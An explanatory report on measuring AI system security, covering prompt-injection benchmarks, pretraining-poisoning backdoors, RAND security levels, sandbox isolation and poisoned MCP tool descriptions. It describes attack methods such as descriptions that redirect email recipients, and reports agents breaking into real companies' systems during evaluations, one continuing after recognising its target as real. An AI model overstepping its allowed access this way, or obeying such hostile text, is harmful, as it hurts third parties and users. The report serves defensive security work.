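A firm worried about hostile emails would prefer Gemini 3 Flash, while one worried about a dishonest plug-in maker would prefer GPT-4.1. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two tests. If the rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order.

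Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate in the usual test, which puts the text in the tool's data, with the higher of its two rates. The median difference was only 1.4 percentage points, but for Gemini 3 Flash it was 65.8. The comparison used identical text in both places, whereas a real attacker would adapt the wording to the place, which might change the order again.

However, the weaknesses followed a pattern. When the researchers used a model's results on three groups of tasks to predict which place would be more dangerous for it in a fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an even more stable pattern within a single task, sorting search results. Models that were easy to manipulate on general document collections were also easy to manipulate on specialised ones, with a correlation of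 0.969. Vulnerability in this task appeared to be "primarily an intrinsic model property".

These findings are compatible if a model has a profile of strengths and weaknesses that persists across products, rather than a single level of security. An average over ten applications hides much of that profile.

### Whether a weak model makes a weak system

Bazinska and colleagues tested single calls partly because they expect a model that is weak in one step to be weak over several. They say this establishes "a lower bound on system security". Strictly, a lower bound would mean that the system is at least as secure as the score suggests, but they argue that it is at least as vulnerable.

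Even in that second sense, the claim holds only if the surrounding software passes the attacker's text to the model and carries out whatever actions the model outputs. The email firm's outgoing filter reduced the success rate from 12% to 3%, and an approval check on every message would reduce it to zero without making the model harder to fool. Sakib and colleagues found that a filter on the agent's tools suppressed the attack in both places. Bazinska and colleagues themselves note that the processing components can make a real agent safer by restricting its actions.

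A snapshot also assumes that the hostile text has reached the model. If a spam filter deleted nine in ten hostile emails, the 12% would fall to 1.2% before the outgoing filter did anything.

The claim has another problem when an attack needs several steps. In one of the paper's examples, a research agent reads websites and writes reports for an agent that trades shares. An attacker has to get a hidden instruction from a website into a report, then use the report to trick the trading agent into placing an order. The researchers propose using the lower of the two vulnerability scores as a lower bound on the risk to the whole system.

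Suppose the first step works 60% of the time, and the second works 50% of the time once the first has succeeded. The proposed bound is 50%, but the chance that both steps work on one try is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The lower of the two success rates is therefore a maximum for a single try at this attack. Attackers who can repeat each step separately may do better than 50%, and they may also find other routes, so the risk to the system could be above or below 50%.

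A good score doesn't guarantee a secure system either. An attacker can lead a model towards a forbidden answer through a series of requests, each slightly bolder than the last, and b3 doesn't test this.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues make the opposite claim in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). They call the results of their public competition an "upper bound" on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. In the competition, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, and an attack normally counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harm from its user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

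A stranger who emails the law office would know much less. But the average includes beginners' attempts, as it did for the submissions against MELON, so 8.5% is an upper limit only for attackers no better than that average.

### Guardrails inside the score

Tests of an AI model often measure more than its weights. Companies that keep their weights private usually filter the model's inputs and outputs, and a tester who sends text over the internet can't turn those filters off. Bazinska and colleagues found that the most secure models in their ranking were closed, but they warn that the ranking compares whole systems with open models tested without such filters.

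For example, suppose an open model and a closed model each obey 40% of hostile instructions, but the closed model's provider has a filter that blocks half of those responses. They would score 40% and 20% on the benchmark, although the models themselves are equally vulnerable. The 20% figure is useful for a customer who has to use the provider's service, but someone who obtained the closed model's weights and ran them without the filter would get the 40% rate.

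The provider's filter may also work better on a benchmark than on a customer's data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares 15 programs that detect prompt injection, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless text. PIGuard came first on one benchmark, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%. For three pairs of benchmarks, the correlations between the programs' rankings were between 0.01 and 0.31, and none was statistically significant.

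Providers could help show how much of a system's security comes from the model itself by publishing results for the same weights with and without their filters. Buyers can run that comparison themselves on an open model.

### Poisoned training data

A poisoned model that passes every test is the hardest case for a benchmark. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how much text an attacker would need to create one. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

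The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

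The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which is much less harmful than forwarding a client's letters would be. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

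Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed some of these questions in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path with a company's name in it. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

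Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% respectively at the largest size. Hu and colleagues conclude that such tests give "no hint" of the backdoor.

This attack needed far more poisoned text than the earlier one: roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training text. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different type of trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests. Neither study shows that 250 documents could make an agent run harmful commands, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

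Records of the training data could provide evidence of a backdoor, although Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document. A developer could also plant known backdoors in copies of its model and see whether its testers find them. If the testers usually failed, their finding no backdoor in the real model would be only weak evidence that it has none.

Finding a backdoor might not solve the problem because, according to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), nobody yet knows how to remove one effectively from a deployed model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. The email firm could do this without knowing the trigger, since a poisoned model still has to request the forbidden forwarding.

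### Recovering training data

A model can memorise parts of its training text, and an attacker may be able to make it repeat them. Bazinska and colleagues list training data among the things an attacker might want to extract, but none of their ten applications tests whether an attacker can extract it. Their data theft tests cover material in the model's context during the attack, such as the standing instructions or the chat history.

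The difference would matter if the email firm trained its model further on the law office's old letters. Restricting access to the mailbox wouldn't protect a letter that the model had memorised, and the email firm's other customers might be able to extract it.

The firm could measure this risk by adding 1,000 invented letters to the training data, each with a unique account number, and paying testers to recover the numbers. If they recovered 30, the firm would know that 3% of such letters were exposed to those testers. If they recovered none, the firm could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%, but only for the attacks they had tried. The firm can't run this test on the developer's original training data, so it would need evidence from the developer about that data.

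### What a buyer can infer

The researchers chose b3's 210 attacks because they worked well, and the score gives partial credit, so a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of attacks on a finished product would succeed. For the legal assistant, the score averages how closely the email's address and its text match what the attacker wanted. A model that sent a harmless note to the attacker's address could score about 0.5 without revealing anything about a witness.

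The score is more useful for comparing models. If the email firm were choosing between Grok 4 at 0.20 and Qwen3-32B at 0.59, the gap would be a good reason to try Grok 4 first. The gap between GPT-5 at 0.28 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.29 is too small to matter, since another set of attacks could reverse it. The firm should give more weight to the results for hidden instructions in documents than to the total, which includes the swearing test. It would also need to check that the model handles email well, because b3 doesn't measure usefulness.

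If the model scores poorly, the firm should expect it to be fooled and limit what the assistant can do without approval. A good score wouldn't justify removing those limits, since attackers can try attacks other than the 210 in the test. The score also doesn't cover theft of the model's weights, which depends on the infrastructure.

The law office is buying a finished assistant, so a test of the whole product is more useful to it than a model's score. Some testing is moving toward whole products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan, the company behind the competition with 464 participants, held further rounds through August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack production agent harnesses, the software that companies use to run models as agents.

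## Measuring the infrastructure

Someone who wants to steal the email assistant's model, or read the emails passing through it, can attack the servers instead of the model. Security engineers have been examining servers for decades, so existing methods are more likely to be enough here than in any other part of an AI system.

### The layers under the model

The infrastructure has several layers, and engineers already have ways to check each one.

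| Layer | What an attacker gains | Established measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (the chips that run the model) and their drivers | Control of the machine, or a way into another customer's part of it | Known flaws, and how quickly the owner installs fixes |
| Serving software, which passes requests to the model | The letters being processed, and the power to alter replies | Known flaws and their severity scores |
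| Stored weights | A copy of the model | The number of copies and of people who can read them; encryption that meets the US standard FIPS 140-3 |
| Identity and access | Whatever a legitimate user can do | Audits against NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive US government information |
| Network limits | A route for carrying data out | Attempts to reach forbidden addresses; caps on outgoing data |
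| Isolated environments where agents run code | A route to other machines | Attempts to get out |

The results include counts, days and passes or fails, so adding them up makes little sense. Strength in one layer also doesn't make up for weakness in another. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, points out that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its model weights if somebody keeps a less secure copy.

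An intruder may not need a software flaw. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to 40 large technology firms. The group got in through a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating. A list of everyone who could reach the model might have revealed this route, which would not have appeared in a list of unpatched software.

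Caps on outgoing data are useful because model weights are large. Copying a one-terabyte model from servers that can send out only 10 kilobytes a second would take a little over three years. An engineer can test the cap by sending a file and timing it. Ten kilobytes a second is roughly 1,700 English words a second, which is plenty for a law office but far too little for a service with millions of users. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such caps very effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and wouldn't work anyway. A cap also doesn't protect a company's research ideas. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a person could pass on some of these in a brief conversation.

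### Cataloguing and scoring a flaw

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) holds the official record of a flaw in vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, published on 2 February 2026, affected versions leaked information about the server's memory, which an attacker could combine with a second flaw to run commands on the server. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem.

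To score a flaw under version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers a set of questions, and each answer has a fixed value:

| Question | Answer for this flaw | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What account does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
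| How much integrity is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | High | 0.56 |

The first four values give the exploitability and the last three give the impact:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. *CVE-2026-22778*, from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), lists the same score. CVSS rates any score of 9.0 or higher as "critical".

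The analyst has to use judgment to choose the answers, although the arithmetic is exact. The analyst answered "none" to the question about accounts because, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains, vLLM has no login unless its owner adds one. If an attacker had needed an ordinary account, the score would have been 8.8, which is "high" rather than "critical". The analyst also scored the two flaws together. NVD classifies the entry as an information leak, and a leak alone would have scored 5.3 if it caused a low loss of confidentiality and no other harm.

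### What the score leaves out

A CVSS score also depends on whether the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. The vLLM flaw was rated as not spreading. But if the email firm served its model with an affected version, an intruder could replace the model's output with a request to forward letters, and the wrapper might carry it out. The harm would then be in the mailbox, which is a separate system. Counting this spread would raise the score only from 9.8 to 10, the maximum.

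CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own circumstances. If the bakery rated confidentiality, integrity and availability as unimportant, its adjusted score would be 8.0, while the law office's would still be 9.8 if it rated all three as very important. The 1.8-point gap is a poor measure of how much worse a leak would be for the law office. The score also isn't a probability and doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

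The unadjusted score also describes the flaw, so it is the same for every company that runs the software. To compare companies, a buyer could ask how many days each one kept running an affected version after the fix came out, and whether strangers could reach the server during that time.

Totals for the whole industry are harder to interpret. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 6,086 AI-related entries in the CVE catalogue for 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. The researchers, who work for TrendAI, a company that sells security products, used a keyword search and then a language model to decide which entries were about AI. Just over half of the entries concerned graphics chips and other AI hardware, a category that includes Nvidia's drivers, which also run on gaming computers.

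The annual count jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited TensorFlow, its own machine-learning software. As Christey warned, such counts partly reflect how hard people have looked for flaws. Because many entries lack a score, the 1,593 flaws rated high or critical make up 49% of scored entries but only 26% of all entries. Girnus and colleagues in one place mistakenly give the 26% as the share of scored flaws.

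### RAND's five security levels

A company could fix every known flaw and still lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, therefore starts with the attacker. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by who would probably fail to steal the weights:

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
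| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | An interface that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
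| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. The experts helped rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

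The email firm's 3% attack success rate applies to 200 particular emails. A security level instead specifies the attacker and covers any method that attacker might use, including ones nobody has listed. This is closer to what an owner wants to know, but RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can "likely" thwart, without giving a probability. If "likely" meant that nine in ten operations fail, and 20 groups each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 88%.

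RAND notes that reuse also makes cost estimates misleading for attacks by states. A state that has spent, say, $500,000 on a way to break into a web browser can use it again for much less.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's top level. It describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who have a budget of up to $1 billion and spend years on the operation. RAND's levels cover only theft of the weights, while the draft also covers sabotage, loss of availability and the theft of research.

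Under the draft, the most sensitive computers sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Agents that write and run their own experiments do so in confined environments outside the enclaves.

### Verifying the higher levels

An auditor can check most of the measures on RAND's lists, such as multifactor authentication for staff, but it is much harder to check whether those measures would stop the attackers each list is meant to stop. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could significantly hinder the most capable states.

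Companies can also hire people to attack their systems. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with access to the system's design, and at SL4 it adds attempts to get the weights out. But ten testers working for six months put in five person-years, while the attacker in the SL5 draft would put in 2,000 over two years. The testers' failure to get in is therefore weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker with 400 times the effort and methods the testers have never seen.

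Individual parts of the defence are easier to test. A company could create a fake weights file the same size as the real one, ask an employee to smuggle it out, and record how far the file got and when anyone noticed. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a record of the software it started with, so that someone elsewhere can check whether it is the approved version.

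Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current attestation and related protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of these checks, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data, so signed software can pass an attestation check and still be used in a theft.

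RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The draft's organisers want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, but the draft leaves major questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

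The security levels that AI companies have reached are mostly guesswork. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at about SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that these levels were not publicly stated anywhere and gave only a personal estimate.

### Testing isolation

When an agent writes and runs code, its owner usually confines it to a container or a virtual machine, which are two ways of separating a program from the rest of a computer. A basic test of this isolation has four steps:

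1. List everything the agent must not reach, such as the public internet, the company's other servers and files belonging to other agents.
2. From inside the environment, try to reach each item on the list.
3. Try to break through the barrier itself, for example by looking for flaws in the container software.
4. Repeat the test whenever the environment or the agent changes.

The second step tests the configuration, and a failed connection is good evidence that the owner has blocked that route. The third step tests the design, and its result depends on the testers' skill. An environment needs both tests. The OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face escaped through a flaw nobody had known about, which a check of the settings would probably have missed.

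Anthropic's evaluations had the opposite problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Some of the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise and got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

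Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If incidents were independent, an observer would need to watch about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Trying to open a public web page from inside the environment could have revealed the open connection on the first attempt. Anthropic says checking all internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

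In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from January 2026 that its first search had missed. That search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

A correct configuration can also become wrong without anyone changing it. The testing company Irregular, which built the environments, had unknowingly given a fictional company the same name as a real website. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it needs to recheck its scenarios before each run because people are constantly registering new websites.

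### Where an agent's behaviour matters

Ordinary methods can measure much of this layer. The email firm can count its unpatched flaws, the copies of its model and the people with access to those copies, and it can test which addresses its servers can reach. These checks matter whether the intruder is a person or an AI model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to the most advanced models could lead to neglect of basics such as authentication and resistance to phishing. The weak passwords in Anthropic's incidents support that warning.

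Ordinary checks work less well when the program inside the infrastructure is an agent. Rescorla notes that ordinary software is largely predictable, especially in normal use, but AI models are not. A payroll program will probably never use an internet connection it doesn't need, but an agent that can't finish its task may look for another way and find the connection. The danger from the same misconfiguration therefore depends on which model is running. In Anthropic's three July incidents, one model continued after identifying its target as real, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped.

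Anthropic seems to have changed its emphasis. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Both explanations can be partly right, since closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins and a more cautious model might have left the real companies alone.

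The results of isolation tests can also go out of date even when the software around the agent hasn't changed. A container that held last year's model may not hold a new one that is better at finding flaws. The owner would need to repeat the third step of the test with the new model, or with an attacker at least as capable.

Monitoring is also harder, because the logs of a cybersecurity test are full of attacks that the agent is supposed to make. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident. The Record reported that Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called Irregular's account "full of excuses". His criticism is fair for environments that are supposed to have no internet access,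 because any outside connection is then a reason to stop the run, whatever the agent intended. But Irregular says that some realistic tests need limited internet access, and in those tests an outside connection alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

Isolation tests help least when an agent misuses access that its owner gave it on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no barrier for it to break.

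Similarly, the firm can confirm that the email assistant's servers connect only to the mailbox and the calendar plug-in. But a client's letter could reach a stranger through the mailbox, and the firm can't cut off the mailbox without making the assistant useless.

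## Measuring third-party tools and plug-ins

The email firm allows the connection to the calendar plug-in on purpose, so its system will pass an isolation test even if the plug-in is unsafe. The firm has to assess the plug-in's own security.

### How a tool connects to a model

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools in this way. Their descriptions reach the model in three steps:

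1. The agent's software asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs that the tool accepts.
3. The agent's software copies this text into the model's input, next to the descriptions of every other connected tool.

The model can then call the tools in the usual loop, and each answer becomes part of its input.

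A tool can do harm through its code, its description or the data it returns. The code can leak or destroy data, and if it runs on the user's own computer, it can usually read any file the user can. The description can contain malicious instructions to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. The returned data can also contain malicious instructions, even if the tool's maker is honest. For example, a stranger could write them into the notes of a meeting invitation that a calendar tool returns.

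A poisoned description can work even if nobody uses the tool, because the model reads the description in advance. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a description that tells the model to change the recipient of every email to an outside address, supposedly for secure routing. When the lawyer next sends an email, the model calls the firm's own mail tool with the attacker's address. Someone who examined only the code of the two tools would find nothing wrong with either.

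### Why a tool's neighbours matter

Suppose the plug-in's maker also sells it, unchanged, to a company whose assistant only books meeting rooms. A stranger sends both assistants an invitation with hidden instructions to find the latest letter about a merger and copy it into a new invitation to the stranger. The room-booking assistant has no letters to find, but the email assistant can search the mailbox, and the plug-in then sends the letter out.

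In a blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to explain such cases. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, is exposed to text from untrusted people and can send information out. Each of these conditions can come from a different tool. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. They conclude that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous by itself.

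A tester could therefore be right to approve the plug-in for room booking even though it is not secure in the email assistant. Nobody could test the plug-in with every possible set of other tools, since just 20 tools form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more.

The tool can also change after the test. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched after its second use to one that manipulated the agent into exposing WhatsApp messages. According to the NSA, a server that users have approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

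A passing certificate therefore covers one version of a tool, installed with one set of other tools, on one date. A failing grade is much more likely to hold in other settings. A plug-in that runs any command a stranger sends it is dangerous in both products. This is the best reason to keep measuring tools one at a time, and it applies to bad code, excessive permissions and unknown publishers.

If the firm labelled each tool with whichever of the three abilities it had, it could see at once whether a set of tools had all three. MCP already lets a server label a tool as read-only, for example. In March 2026, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for labels about trust and sensitive data was still a draft. MCP's maintainers warn that an untrustworthy server can supply false labels, so the firm would have to check them or write its own. Labels wouldn't help the firm choose between two calendar plug-ins,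 because the mailbox alone gives the assistant all three abilities.

### Surveys of tools and skills

Several research teams have searched thousands of tools for flaws, and their results depend heavily on what they counted. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. They collected skills from two online marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned 31,132 of them with a program that combines fixed rules with a language model. The program found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of the skills scanned.

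Liu and colleagues use that word for deliberately malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely risky, because their scanner can't reliably tell these apart. A skill counts if it requests more access than it needs or doesn't specify exact versions of the outside components it uses. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the skills for security testing, but these are supposed to contain attack code.

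On a hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the scanner's findings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the flaws. If those figures held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 27% (26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825). The scanner's false alarms and missed flaws would then roughly cancel out, and the definition would affect the result much more than those errors.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a search of 39,884 collections of MCP server code for one type of flaw, where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. The researchers found 67 vulnerable servers that nobody had reported before, and all of them received numbers in the CVE catalogue.

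For *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Padilla (2026) confirmed that 640 servers were running on the internet in July 2026 and sent test requests to 414 of them. The tests found 68 flaws worth reporting, including one that let a caller interfere with a server's database commands. Padilla had published full details of 19 when the paper appeared, so outsiders couldn't yet check the other 49.

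| Survey | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Text and code of 31,132 skills | Malicious, careless or risky patterns | 26.1% of skills had at least one |
| *VIPER-MCP* | Code of 39,884 servers | New flaws in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation | 67 servers, or about 0.17% |
| Padilla | Behaviour of 414 running servers | Flaws worth reporting, in ten categories | 68 flaws |

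The first percentage is more than 150 times the second, but this doesn't mean skills are 150 times as dangerous as servers. A skill that asks for too much access may never harm anyone, and *VIPER-MCP* left out already known flaws. Padilla's result isn't a share of servers, because one server can have several flaws.

Studies report different figures even for a simple property such as whether a server requires a login. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 servers in which 40.55% had no authentication of any kind. A server that requires a secret key but doesn't use OAuth would count only in the first figure. The two samples also differ. A missing login isn't necessarily a security flaw, since a public weather tool, for example, may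 not need one.

Catalogues of known flaws are even less informative about the typical tool. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 87.5% of 24 confirmed MCP flaws were rated high or critical. Serious flaws are more likely to be reported and catalogued, so the figure reflects what gets into the catalogue more than the state of MCP servers in general.

### Tests of poisoned descriptions

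None of these surveys measures how often a model would obey a hostile description. Wang and colleagues tested this with 45 real MCP servers, 353 of their tools and 1,348 test cases. In each case, they added a poisoned description to the model's input, made an ordinary request and recorded the call the model wrote. They counted the attack as a success only if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose.

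The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model settings, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Poisoned tool descriptions that changed a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues recorded a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself, because such a call is easier to notice. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed, and counting them as successes would have raised the reported rates.

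Where the hostile text appeared also mattered here. Attacks written for a tool's returned data succeeded only 0.1% of the time on one model when the team put them into tool descriptions, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions.

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested newer models in July 2026 and let the tool calls run. They planted a secret in a file, then connected each agent to a legitimate server with five tools and to a malicious server. They combined 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 set-ups. Eleven of the set-ups used agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents), and one used OpenAI's interface directly.

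Of the 9,215 runs with a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. In most of these, the agent's software had carried out a call containing the attacker's address or read a file it should not have. The attacker's address received a request in 742 runs (8.1%) and the secret in 255 (2.8%). The last two figures understate the danger, because in 1,067 runs the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in that call.

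Success rates for the same 45 attacks ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, so the danger of a poisoned tool depends on the model as well as on the other tools. The 0.4% excludes runs that the provider's filter stopped before the model replied. If the attacks had succeeded in all of those runs, the rate would have been 13.5%. The attacks came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. The researchers also didn't adapt the attacks to each model.

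None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, but the rate for Llama 4 Maverick alone varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. Pydantic AI had an overall rate of 16.6% because it refuses a second tool with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks.

Users may not notice these attacks. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), 98% of the attacks that tried to make GPT-4o run a command succeeded, while the agent completed 99% of what users asked for. Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which compares older and newer models on eight attacks, the newer models mostly resisted persuasive wording better. For example, the average success rate of one such attack fell from 35% to 17%. But attacks that needed only the presence of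 a malicious tool still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

### What to measure for each tool

**Breadth of permissions.** The firm can compare the permissions a tool has with the ones it needs. If the calendar plug-in has five permissions and needs only two, it has three too many. The number alone is a crude measure, since permission to read the whole mailbox matters far more than permission to see the lawyer's time zone. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, to which users gave blanket access. A malicious tool could read their private code and publish it in a public repository.

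Permissions become more important as agents make greater use of tools that can change outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites research by Stein on 177,436 tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 responses to NIST's request for advice. One of the most common recommendations was to limit access to what each task needs.

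**Signed origin.** A publisher can attach a cryptographic signature to a tool, which lets the firm check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. This protects against a criminal who copies the tool, adds hostile code and offers it under the same name, but not against a dishonest publisher, who can sign a malicious tool.

With version pinning, the firm stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the plug-in's description and list of inputs when it approves the plug-in. If even one letter of either changes, the hash changes too, and the assistant can stop using the plug-in until someone has reviewed it. This would have detected the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that makes this comparison, although it needs little computing power.

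If a plug-in runs on its maker's servers, the maker can change the code without changing the description, so pinning the description's hash will not detect the change. Pinning also gives no protection against hostile text in a meeting invitation.

**Time to fix.** The firm can record how many days the maker takes to fix a reported flaw, and how many days the firm then takes to install the fix. Pinning a tool to a fixed version makes the second number larger. A firm that spends 14 days reviewing each new version runs the flawed one for 14 more days. Accepting updates automatically avoids this delay, but it also lets in poisoned updates immediately. Some tools will never get a fix because, as the NSA notes, many popular servers are no longer actively maintained.

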